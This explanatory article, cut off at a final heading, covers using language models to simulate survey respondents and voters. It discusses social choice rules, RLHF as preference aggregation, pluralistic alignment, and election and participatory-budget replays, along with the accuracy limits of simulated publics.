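# Simulating Population Preferences with AI for Collective Decisions and Pluralistic Alignment

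## What it means for an AI to represent a population

Researchers, governments and companies have begun to use artificial intelligence to work out what a group of people wants. They give a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) a description of a person, or a record of that person's earlier answers, and ask it how the person would answer a survey question, vote on a proposal or argue in a meeting. Repeating this with many descriptions or records produces a simulated population. Developers face a related problem when they decide how an AI system should behave, because its users disagree about that too. Work on these problems draws on survey research, machine learning and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision.

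A public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, shows why there is demand for AI that can represent a population. In 2025 the local government and Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, asked residents online about the area's next 25 years. Government Technology reported that 7,890 residents responded over a million times in 33 days, and the BG 2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) credits them with about 4,000 different ideas. That would be a very high turnout for a town-hall meeting, but StateScoop put the area's population at 150,000, so roughly 19 in 20 residents (some of them children) took no part.

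In Bowling Green, AI helped to sort what people had written. Suppose a planning office elsewhere also wants the views of residents who hadn't taken part. It uses census data to write a profile for each of them, with age, sex, education and neighbourhood, and asks a language model what that person would have said about closing downtown streets to cars. It gets the answers the same afternoon, at very little cost. How the office should interpret them depends first on what it plans to do with them.

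### Four uses

It may only want to estimate what share of the absent residents would support car-free streets. The simulation then serves as a poll, and people still make the decision. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about political campaigns that could question simulated focus groups instead of real ones. Some public bodies already do something similar on a small scale. In *Report of Group A*, Mastumoto describes a local government whose staff try out ideas on fictional citizens generated by AI. Because the training data has limits, the staff do not base policy directly on the fictional citizens' responses, and they survey actual citizens before they decide.

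The office could go further and add the simulated answers to the count, so that the model casts votes for absent people. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested how well models can predict people's choices. They took policies from the programmes of the two leading candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election, asked citizens to choose among them, trained language models on some of the choices and had the models predict the rest. The models did better than a rule that assumes everyone backs every proposal from their own side's candidate. If such predictions enter a binding count, a wrong one deprives somebody of their vote, which is more serious than a one-point error in a poll.

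A third possibility is to let the model speak for absent people in deliberation, where participants exchange reasons before they decide. Like a human representative, it might act as a delegate who follows instructions or as a trustee who uses judgement. In either role it has to produce arguments and respond to other people's, and producing them is the easier task. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) put simulated Korean citizens in groups of six for three rounds of debate, and between 35 and 50% of them changed sides. The researchers then reran the debates but showed each simulated citizen only its own earlier turns. For five of the six language models they tested, the groups reached nearly the same final positions. Frequent changes of mind in a simulated debate are therefore weak evidence that the participants influenced one another.

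Finally, people's preferences can determine how an AI model behaves. A chatbot asked whether cities should ban cars downtown has to respond in some way, but its users disagree about what a good answer would be. Developers collect judgements from a limited number of people, train a model to predict what people would say about answers nobody has judged, and adjust the chatbot to match those predictions. The result is a collective decision made without a vote, and it applies to everyone who uses the chatbot.

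### Profiles, rules and axioms

In social choice theory, a preference profile is the list of every individual's preferences over the options. In the planning office's case, real residents supply some of the entries and the model supplies the others. An aggregation rule, or voting rule, turns a profile into one collective result, which may be a winner, a ranking, a set of winners or a lottery. Ordinary voting rules use only the ballots, so a simulated ballot counts as much as a real one, however uncertain the prediction behind it.

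An axiom is a precisely stated condition that an aggregation rule may be required to meet. Anonymity, for example, requires that the result stay the same if any two people swap ballots. Neutrality requires that the rule treat the options equally. Axioms let theorists compare rules without arguing over particular elections, and sometimes only one rule satisfies a given set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible profile, satisfies anonymity and neutrality, and responds positively when voters move towards an option.

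It gets harder with three options. The table shows how three voters rank options A, B and C, and the points each ballot gives under a rule explained below.

| Voter | Ballot | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A over B over C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B over C over A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | C over A over B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter has a perfectly consistent ranking, and yet the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters would rather have some other particular option. (Changing the rule does not make such trouble go away entirely: Arrow's theorem shows that no way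 of ranking three or more options meets a short list of plausible axioms.)

Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed counting points. With three options, a ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. On these ballots each option gets three points, so the Borda count produces a tie where majority voting produces a cycle. An option's points also equal the number of times a voter prefers it to another option. Each of the three voters compares option A with two others, and A wins three of these six comparisons. Its Borda score, the share of comparisons it wins, is one half.

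Real profiles are seldom this symmetrical, but the choice of rule can still decide the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Candidate A has the most first places, with eight. Candidate C beats every rival in a two-way contest, though it beats B by only 11 votes to 10. Candidate B has the most Borda points, with 44 against 38 for C. The same ballots can therefore produce three different winners, each with a respectable argument behind it. Even with a flawless simulation of the population, the planning office would have to pick a rule before it knew what to do.

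### How chatbot training combines preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method for training language models, acts as an aggregation rule because it turns conflicting preferences into one collective ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Annotators, people hired to judge outputs, see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score, fitted so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one response to the other. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response X to response Y and the other 30% firmly prefer Y. In the standard version of the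 method, the fitted gap is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. It would be the same if all the annotators were unsure and each chose X seven times in ten, so the scores don't distinguish disagreement from shared uncertainty. Training the language model can then amplify the majority's preference. Under ideal conditions, it multiplies the odds of X against Y by 70/30 raised to a power β, which sets how strongly training favours high scores. If X and Y start out equally likely and β is 5, X ends up about 69 times as likely as Y, and Y appears less than 2% of the time even though 30% of annotators preferred it. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the method ranks responses by their Borda scores.

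### Pluralistic alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment aims to do this for people whose values conflict, without averaging away their disagreement as noise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three forms of pluralistic alignment that researchers still use. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with an invented city where 50% of residents want many more car-free streets, 30% want more of them with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

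An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, so it would lay out all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence or if significant parts of the population agree with it. In practice, someone has to decide which answers qualify, and deciding badly gives fringe positions undeserved legitimacy.

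A steerable model adopts a perspective on request, which an AI representative needs to be able to do. For example, a model asked to prioritise access for people with limited mobility should work out what that priority implies and apply it consistently. However, if the requested perspective is a broad label such as "older resident", the model may produce a stereotype that few older residents would recognise.

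Distributional pluralism means giving answers in the same proportions as a population does. If half the population gives one answer, 30% a second and 20% a third, the model gives each answer at that rate over many runs. Simulating a public requires this, but it is a strange property in an adviser. A user who asks once gets one position chosen at random, and harmful opinions come up as often as people hold them. The model also needs a specific population to match, and a chatbot with users all over the world has no obvious one.

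Wu and Bodhwani argue that, for all three forms, calling a model pluralistic means little unless the claim names the people whose preferences are the standard. A country, a city and an age group are different standards, even when the data come from one survey. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 aimed for one of the three forms and named a reference group based on data about real people.

### Four levels of being right

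The planning office can check its simulated residents against some real ones at four levels. At the individual level, it measures individual accuracy, the share of predicted answers that match the answer the same person gave. At the group level, it measures group error, the gap between simulated and actual support within a group such as renters. At the population level, it compares the simulated and actual distributions of answers across the whole city. At the decision level, it checks whether the simulated profile leads to the same collective decision as the real one under the chosen voting rule.

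If every predicted ballot were correct, the simulation would be right at all four levels. Otherwise, success at one level does not guarantee success at another, and improving accuracy at one level sometimes reduces it at another. Suppose 80% of a group supports car-free streets, and a model knows only who belongs to the group. If it predicts "support" for everyone, it is right about 80% of individuals but reports unanimous support, a group error of 20 percentage points. If it instead assigns support at random to 80% of members, it gets the group exactly right, but its expected individual accuracy falls to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). Random assignment is therefore better for a poll, while predicting "support" for everyone is better for casting a particular person's vote.

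Errors in different groups can also cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani give the extreme case, in which two groups of equal size have 80% and 20% support, and the model swaps the two figures. The model correctly estimates 50% support across the population but is wrong by 60 points about each group.

That case is hypothetical, but milder versions appear in real data. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models with 843 Americans who had said how strongly they would support affordable housing two miles from home and an eighth of a mile from home. When the project was closer, support fell by 0.285 points more among owners than among renters on a four-point scale. The difference was 0.242 for the best model, Qwen 2.5 14B. But the model understated the difference among Republicans and overstated it among Independents, and its answers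 within a typical group had only about a tenth of the variance of the human answers. A planner who checked only the overall difference would have missed that the model had nearly erased disagreement within groups. Qwen 2.5 14B is a small model from 2024, so its exact scores are weak evidence about current systems. The loss of variety persists, however. Jang and colleagues found that two people simulated by GPT-6 Sol with the same sex, age band, education and region chose the same pair of options nearly half the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people.

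eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes one attempt to test for this directly. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, gives a model a group's demographics and some of its earlier answers, then compares the predicted spread of answers to a new question with the actual spread. No shared standard yet exists for how close is close enough.

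A voting rule can produce the right collective decision despite a large error in the simulation, or the wrong one because of a small error. If 70% of residents support a measure and the simulation puts support at 95%, the measure passes either way, so a correct winner is poor evidence of an accurate simulation. A small error can change the result if, for example, voter 3 in the table did not vote and a model predicts their ranking as C over B over A, with the correct first choice but the other two swapped. The distribution of first choices is still correct, with one for each option. But B now beats both A and C by two votes to one and leads the Borda count with four points, so a three-way tie has become a clear win for B, the option voter 3 likes least.

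How much such an error matters depends on the voting rule as well as the model. In the example with 21 voters, C beats B by 11 to 10, so one ballot wrongly predicted to rank B above C reverses that result and makes B the candidate who beats all the others. Under the Borda count, B was already ahead, and the same error only adds to its lead.

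## Do simulated respondents match human survey samples?

Before the planning office relies on simulated residents, it can simulate a survey that real people have already answered and compare the results. The usual method is silicon sampling. Researchers choose attributes such as sex, age and education, and pick a combination that some real respondents share. They turn this into a persona, a short description of the person the model should answer as, and ask the model the survey's questions. They repeat the process until the simulated sample is the size they want.

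*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) simulates respondents from groups such as American-born men aged 40 to 49. One prompt presents the year and those attributes as a short interview, adds three of the simulated man's earlier answers (for instance, that he believes in God), and asks whether he believes in heaven. The model must reply with only the number of an option. Each respondent answers 100 questions in random order, with a new prompt for each. With 100 simulated respondents in each of 1,333 groups, that came to 13.33 million prompts per model.

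The idea of using language models to simulate survey respondents dates from 2023. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early language model, backstories built from the demographics of Americans in an election survey. The model's answers reproduced the survey's distribution of opinions. In their hardest test, Argyle and colleagues supplied eleven of a person's answers and had the model fill in a twelfth, but they compared patterns across the sample and did not check whether the model was right about each individual. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers varied less than human ones. Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced, so both findings need checking against newer models.

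### Answer shares and spread

Simulated respondents match human samples best on answer shares, the percentages of people who choose each option. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of respondents who would have to switch answers for the simulated and human distributions to match. On questions that it classes as new, the error was 3.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with a few examples in the prompt, and 4.7% for a specialised model small enough to run on a laptop. These errors are small enough for a rough poll, but simpler methods can achieve some of this accuracy. In a separate test on held-out questions from familiar survey series, the specialised model's error was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for an ordinary statistical model using demographics and 5.6% for quoting the national figure.

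Results are worse when a model has to simulate individual people. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the demographic details of 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken part in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values. They simulated each person 30 times on 27 questions about immigration and ethics. They did this with both the usual slow method, which asks a few questions per prompt in a fresh session each time, and a fast method, which puts the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. The fast method took about a seventh of the time, cost half as much and was no less accurate.

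With both methods, the average answer to a question was off by about 0.4 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. The error was much larger on some questions. When asked whether immigration gives asylum to persecuted people, real Singaporeans averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 ("disagree") to 2 ("agree"), while the slow simulation averaged 1.76.

The simulated answers varied much less than the human ones, keeping on average 24% of the human standard deviation with the slow method and 23% with the fast one. On eight of the 27 questions, all the simulated respondents gave the same answer. For example, every simulated Singaporean chose 1, "never justifiable", on whether benefits fraud can be justified, while real respondents averaged 2.5 out of 10. The model preserved the most variation on homosexuality, a subject of open moral disagreement in Singapore,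 where the slow method kept 70% of the standard deviation.

A simulated public like this has hardly anyone with a minority view, so it would be useless for finding out how many people object to a proposal or how strongly.

### Respondents who match nobody

A simulation can get the share of every answer right and still combine the answers in ways that no real person does. Say a planning office asks 100 residents whether to close downtown streets to cars and whether to raise parking charges. Fifty say yes to both and fifty say no to both. If a program simulates 100 residents by drawing each answer separately, with a 50% chance of yes, about 25 will give each of the four possible combinations. The totals for each question will be about right, but about half of the simulated residents will support one measure and oppose the other, which none of the real residents did.

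This matters whenever a decision involves more than one question. If the council offers both measures as a package, and residents support it only if they want both parts, real support is 50% and simulated support is 25%. A candidate looking for voters who want both car-free streets and cheap parking would find 25 in the simulation and none in the city. A voting rule that allocates seats to blocs of like-minded voters would give seats to blocs that don't exist. The problem gets worse as the number of questions grows. If half the residents answered yes to ten questions and the other half answered no to all ten, only one in 512 simulated respondents with independently drawn answers would match a real person.

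Kumagae and Kaneko devised a measure for this, the respondent coverage gap. They treat a person's complete set of answers as a point. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers, over the questions that both answered. On a rating scale, the difference is the gap between the two answers as a fraction of the scale's length. On a question whose options have no order, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't. For every human respondent, they find the nearest simulated one and record the distance. They then take the 95th percentile, the distance that only 5% of the humans exceed, and divide it by the same figure for the distance from each human to the nearest other human:

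respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(human → nearest simulated) / d₉₅(human → nearest other human)

A value of 1 means that the simulated sample covers real people as well as a second human sample would. A value above 1 means that some real people have no simulated counterpart as close as the one a second human sample would provide. Using the 95th percentile focuses the measure on people with unusual combinations of views, whom a simulated sample is most likely to miss.

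They applied the measure to two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey (WVS) and the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), using 100 questions from each. They compared six language models with three statistical methods that don't use one. Independent sampling draws each answer separately, as in the parking example. A Gaussian copula also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated. A two-class model assumes that the group contains two types of people, each with its own answer rates. The table gives the coverage gap for each model and method. For the language models, it also gives the gap after the researchers adjusted the answers so that the share choosing each option matched the human share on every question.

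| Source of respondents | WVS | WVS, shares corrected | ANES | ANES, shares corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 1.150 | 1.370 | 1.232 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 1.218 | 1.126 | 1.353 | 1.178 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.145 | 1.347 | 1.217 |
| gemma-4-12B | 1.199 | 1.137 | 1.332 | 1.194 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.140 | 1.346 | 1.202 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.275 | 1.147 | 1.277 | 1.198 |
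| Independent sampling | 1.158 | | 1.250 | |
| Two-class model | 1.105 | | 1.143 | |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | | 1.091 | |
| A second human sample | 1.001 | | 1.000 | |

All six language models did worse than independent sampling, which ignores any connection between answers. This is partly because the models misestimate the share of people who give each answer. On the World Values Survey, correcting these shares removed roughly a third to a half of each model's excess over 1 and put all six slightly ahead of independent sampling. They remained well behind the copula, so the models also combine answers in ways that people don't.

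The comparison gives the statistical methods an advantage, because the researchers fitted and tested them on the same human data. They therefore repeated it in the larger groups, fitting the methods to 100 people and testing them on 100 others. On the World Values Survey, the copula's gap rose from 1.047 to 1.088, still far below the best language model's 1.186. The ranking changed only on the election survey, where Llama-3.3-70B matched independent sampling. However, the statistical methods need real survey answers from the group in question, and an office that already has those may not need a simulation.

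Stronger models helped somewhat. On a smaller set of groups, replacing gpt-5.4-nano with the full GPT-5.4 reduced the gap from 1.270 to 1.199 on the World Values Survey and from 1.390 to 1.262 on the election survey. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than its cheaper counterpart on the election survey (1.250 against 1.356) but slightly worse on the World Values Survey (1.238 against 1.218). Both stronger models slightly outperformed independent sampling on the election survey, but neither came close to the copula. Newer models may do better, but the way these two fell short isn't encouraging. When Kumagae and Kaneko instead measured the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest human, the stronger models' respondents were unusually close to real people. They were believable, but they clustered around typical profiles and missed the unusual ones.

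Other changes had limited effects. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, barely changed the gap. Putting all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt, instead of up to three, reduced the gap in every case but never to the copula's level. Adding more simulated respondents also did little. With 10,000 for every 100 humans, the three models tested at that scale still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey. Kumagae and Kaneko extrapolate from the trend and estimate that it would take at least half a million.

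Most earlier evaluations would have missed all this. One published score measures how well a simulation reproduces the correlations between questions. Independent sampling scores 0.994, almost the same as the 0.995 that two halves of the human sample score against each other. Because the score is computed from group averages, it stays the same when answers are shuffled among the members of a group, even though shuffling breaks up each real person's set of answers.

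### Why the disagreement disappears

Some loss of spread would occur with any prediction method. Ku and colleagues used a 2024 election survey from Taiwan to test how well three language models could predict a respondent's answers to 14 questions, given the person's demographics, 28 of their other answers, and the answer shares for the whole population. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer. A random forest, a standard statistical method, reached 58.3% after training on about 960 other respondents. The random forest's predictions kept 72% of the human standard deviation, while the three language models kept between 67% and 85%.

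A person's answer depends partly on things the predictor has no information about. The safest guess ignores them, so people with the same known characteristics all get the same prediction. If demographics account for 6% of the variance in answers to a question, a model that gave every persona the exact average for its demographic group would keep only about 24% of the standard deviation, because the square root of 0.06 is about 0.24. GPT-5.4 kept a similar share in Singapore.

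The same reasoning makes sense of the most favourable result in this field. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) analyses 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, who read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. Each story described work, family, hobbies and death in a few paragraphs, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. They gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, telling it only that it was an adult American.

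GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The correlation between GPT-5.4's choice and a person's was 0.33, or 0.36 when the model reasoned before answering. The correlation between two people facing the same pair was 0.22, which means they agreed 61% of the time. The model also came close to people on some trade-offs. When it answered directly, the income it would give up for a longer life or for less hardship at work was within 50% of the human figure. GPT-5.4 can't have memorised these results, because the researchers collected its choices before publishing any of them.

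The model can do this without understanding individuals. In the earlier example of a group with 80% support for car-free streets, predicting "support" for everyone is right 80% of the time, while two members chosen at random agree only 68% of the time. Always predicting the majority view is therefore more accurate than using one member's answer to predict another's, even though it never represents the minority view.

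Abdel Haq and colleagues' analysis supports this reading. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice only 74% of the time. After allowing for this inconsistency, the researchers estimate that on average 20% of people truly prefer the less popular story in a pair, and that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference in 86 to 92% of pairs, though with wide margins of error. Telling the model the respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children made no meaningful difference, and neither did adding their answers to eight attitude questions. GPT-5.4's choices are therefore good evidence of which life most Americans would choose, but they don't reliably show who would disagree with the majority.

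### Simulations that use more information

Demographics reveal little about a person, so the obvious remedy is to collect more information. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, on topics ranging from their childhoods to their views on current issues. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. In a revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answers as each participant, with different amounts of information in the prompt. The researchers left the answers the model had to predict out of the prompt and removed test questions that overlapped too closely with the interview.

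| Information used to predict 150 answers from the General Social Survey | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographics alone beat guessing the most common answer by about one percentage point, similar to Taiwan, where a statistical model using only demographics beat the majority answer by 0.4 points. The interviews and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and how consistently people answered. They also closed 57% of the gap in spread between the demographic simulation and the real participants. They didn't help with the economic games, in which the simulated participants behaved more like textbook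 profit-maximisers than the real ones did.

An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which is the simulation's accuracy divided by people's agreement with their own earlier answers. The combined simulation now scores 92% on the same scale. Such figures are less impressive than they sound, because guessing the most common answer for everybody already scores 75%.

It is less clear that a detailed profile helps with questions unlike those in familiar surveys. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then asked the people and their copies the same questions in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes that ranged from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation.

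Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, so a prediction of 6 on a seven-point scale scored 0.833 if the person had answered 5. The copies averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for prompts with only demographics, 0.734 for prompts with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. The detailed profiles better predicted who would answer higher or lower than others, but their average correlation was still weak, at 0.20 against 0.15 for demographics. The copies' average answer to a question was off by 0.35 standard deviations, which the researchers note is roughly as accurate as an estimate from surveying about ten real people.

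This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, but the two studies differ in several ways. Park and colleagues used interviews and a newer model, and tested the model on an established survey about politics, religion and family, which had also come up in the interviews. Peng and colleagues' outcomes were often less related to anything in the profile. Detailed information about a person probably helps most when the new question resembles ones they have already answered. The planning office also faces a practical difficulty, since someone willing to sit through a two-hour interview would presumably also answer a question about car-free streets.

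Another approach tries to reproduce a population's combined answers rather than copy individuals. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Low (2025) generated 300 varied personas without trying to match anyone's demographics. They had the personas answer part of a Pew Research Center survey on trust in science, then used a regression to select 53 of them and weight their answers to match the published totals. On questions not used in the selection, the weighted group's answer shares were typically off by about nine percentage points. Results varied across 14 surveys, and in the worst two the typical error was around 15 points.

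The method needs only published totals, so it is cheap and doesn't require collecting personal details. But it can't distinguish a city where everyone answers two questions yes/yes or no/no from one with the same totals where residents give all four combinations of answers. It also allows negative weights, so a persona's "yes" can lower the estimated support for a proposal. Negative weights are acceptable in a statistical estimate but make no sense as a way of casting votes, because the 53 personas don't represent particular residents.

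### What a matching survey leaves open

Most of these comparisons use surveys with published results that may be in a model's training data, so a close match might show only that the model has memorised the survey. Peng and colleagues raise this worry about earlier tests of simulated individuals, which relied on a narrow set of well-known surveys and experiments. Failures are easier to interpret. For example, the models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested fell short on two of the most heavily studied surveys in the world, where memorisation was most likely to help. Researchers can rule out memorisation by collecting the model's answers before the human results appear, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did, but each such test works only until newer models train on the published results.

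Nobody has yet asked the residents about the planning office's particular streets, so the office has no human answers to compare the simulation with. A good record on other questions is limited reassurance, because accuracy varies so much by subject. In Taiwan, the three language models averaged 67% accuracy in predicting which party a person thought best at improving welfare, but 23% in predicting where the person stood between independence and unification with China. The unification question's 11-point scale makes an exact match harder, but the random forest was still right 56% of the time.

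Human surveys also have gaps. Wang and colleagues note that response rates to American telephone polls fell from 36% in the late 1990s to under 6% about two decades later, and that Republicans and independents have become less likely to respond than Democrats. Pollsters can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age or education, but not for whatever else makes some people not respond. A simulation that matched such a survey perfectly would match the people who answered it, but the planning office wants to know about the people who didn't.

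## Election replays with simulated voters

An election replay tests whether simulated voters reach the same collective decision as real ones, which survey comparisons don't test. Researchers take people whose votes they already have, give a language model each person's profile without the vote, and have it predict the ballot. They then count the simulated ballots under the same aggregation rule as the real ones. This lets them compare both the individual ballots and the overall result. Both comparisons require real ballots. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, which simulates transit referendums in Chicago and Houston without them, could compare its outcomes only with those of optimisation models.

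A simulation can predict most winners correctly even when its vote shares are inaccurate. *General Decision Models* (2026) replays the 2024 US presidential election with about 330,000 simulated voters. It picked the right winner in 47 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, DC), one more than an earlier system. But its errors in vote share were about twice as large as the earlier system's, and every run overestimated the Democratic share. Most states weren't close enough for these errors to change the winner. In a closer race, even a small error could. One of the six Korean elections in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) is the 2022 presidential race, which was decided by 0.73 percentage points, so moving 0.4% of the votes from the winner to the runner-up would have changed the result.

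### A city budget with simulated citizens

In *Generative AI voting* (2024; final version in *EPJ Data Science*, 2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras replayed three US presidential elections and a participatory budget, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In 2023 the Swiss city of Aarau let residents divide 50,000 francs among 33 projects, from a bread tour for 1,500 francs to a water playground for 25,000. Each voter spread ten points over at least three projects. Of the 1,703 voters, 505 had also answered a survey about themselves, their politics and the kinds of projects they favoured, and the researchers turned these answers into profiles. They also replayed a mock vote by 3,314 people on five projects.

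The study reports more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 real-world elections. These 363 are combinations of ballot format, model, profile and aggregation rule: 21 for the presidential elections, 207 for the mock vote and 135 for the actual Aarau vote. The human ballots come from only five votes. The language models, from GPT-3 to DeepSeek R1, are old by now. A small neural network trained on the same profiles slightly outperformed them.

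Majumdar and colleagues take every pair of options where the person preferred one to the other and check whether the simulated ballot has the same preference. The table gives the average share of these pairs that match. The last column is a rough calculation of what random ballots would score if they named one of two candidates, two of five projects, or three of 33.

| Vote | Options | Match with the person's ballot | Random ballot |
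|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | 84.5% | 50% |
| Aarau, mock vote | 5 | 28.0% | 30% |
| Aarau, actual vote | 33 | 5.7% | 8.5% |

The random scores vary with the ballot format and the number of projects named, so the small differences in Aarau mean little. Still, the results give little sign that the models could tell what a particular Aarau resident wanted. The profiles did have some effect, since leaving out the kinds of projects a person favoured reduced the match by 18.1%, while leaving out political interests reduced it by 3.5%.

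The simulated and human elections matched much more closely in their winning projects than in their ballots. Under two proportional rules, which are designed to give each group of voters influence that reflects its size, the average match between the simulated and human results was 69.9%, which was 31.6% higher than under the rule most cities use. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that proportional rules make the result resilient to the models' mistakes.

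### The method of equal shares

Most cities use a greedy rule, which goes through the projects from most votes to fewest and funds each one that still fits the budget. A majority with similar tastes can then take nearly all the money. In *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020) proposed an alternative now known as the method of equal shares, which Aarau used. They proved that it satisfies an axiom guaranteeing proportional representation to groups with common interests.

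The method divides the budget equally among the voters, who can spend their shares only on projects they voted for. Suppose 100 voters hold 1,000 francs each. A new park costs 30,000 and has 40 supporters, so each supporter pays 750 and has 250 left. A sports hall costs 60,000, but its 39 supporters have at most 39,000 francs in total, so the method rejects it. A playground costs 12,000 and has 30 supporters, none of whom voted for the park, so they can fund it by paying 400 each. The greedy rule would have funded the park and the sports hall, leaving 10,000 francs, too little for the playground.

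Supporters who have already spent most of their money count for less. As *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* describes, if a later project needs 500 francs from each supporter who can afford it, someone with 250 left pays 250 and counts as half a vote. At each step the method funds the affordable project with the most votes, counted this way. It often stops early, and according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024), it spends only 45% of the budget on average in real votes. Cities therefore usually add a completion step, such as raising everyone's share a little and running the method again.

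### Does the rule make the result more resilient?

The playground has 30 supporters but needs only 12 if each still has 1,000 francs, so it can lose many votes and still be funded. Random abstention matters even less, because if half the voters stay at home, each remaining voter's share doubles to 2,000 francs, and the 15 remaining playground supporters together have the same 30,000 francs as the original 30.

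In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) found this stability in an experiment where about 1,800 people each voted on one of four invented city budgets, using one of six ballot formats. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the voters and recounted their votes. With equal shares, the funded projects rarely changed, even when the sample included only a quarter to a half of the voters, and the ballot format hardly mattered either. The greedy rule was much less stable. But the researchers assumed that everyone is equally likely to abstain, which they say is unlikely in practice.

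Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) got what looks like the opposite answer in *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*. They took 460 real budget votes and randomly redrew some of the approvals on each ballot, keeping the expected number of approvals the same. With up to 25% of approvals redrawn, the list of winners changed more than half the time in 187 of the votes under equal shares, compared with 77 under the greedy rule. With up to 5% redrawn, the figures were 75 and 17. Under equal shares, one extra approval changes who pays for a project, which changes what those voters can afford next, and so on.

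The two findings are compatible because the teams counted different things. Boehmer and colleagues counted any change to the list of funded projects, even a single project. They also found that, on average, over 95% of funded projects kept their funding under every rule they tested. Equal shares therefore seems to preserve most winners, though small changes to the list are quite likely.

Equal shares also does better in Aarau partly because it selects more winners, and a longer list of cheap winners is easier to match. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) reports that equal shares funded 17 projects there, ten more than the greedy rule would have, and that it tends to replace popular, expensive projects with several cheap ones. When Majumdar and colleagues counted only as many equal-shares winners as the greedy rule had, the advantage in matching the human result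 fell from 31.6% to 22.8%. They also tested what happens when voters drop out at random, and the advantage of equal shares became much smaller when the numbers of winners were equal. Their claim therefore holds in a weaker form. Equal shares does help, but partly because cheap projects win under it almost regardless of the ballots, and that part of the benefit is not evidence that the simulated voters are accurate.

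### Replacing likely abstainers

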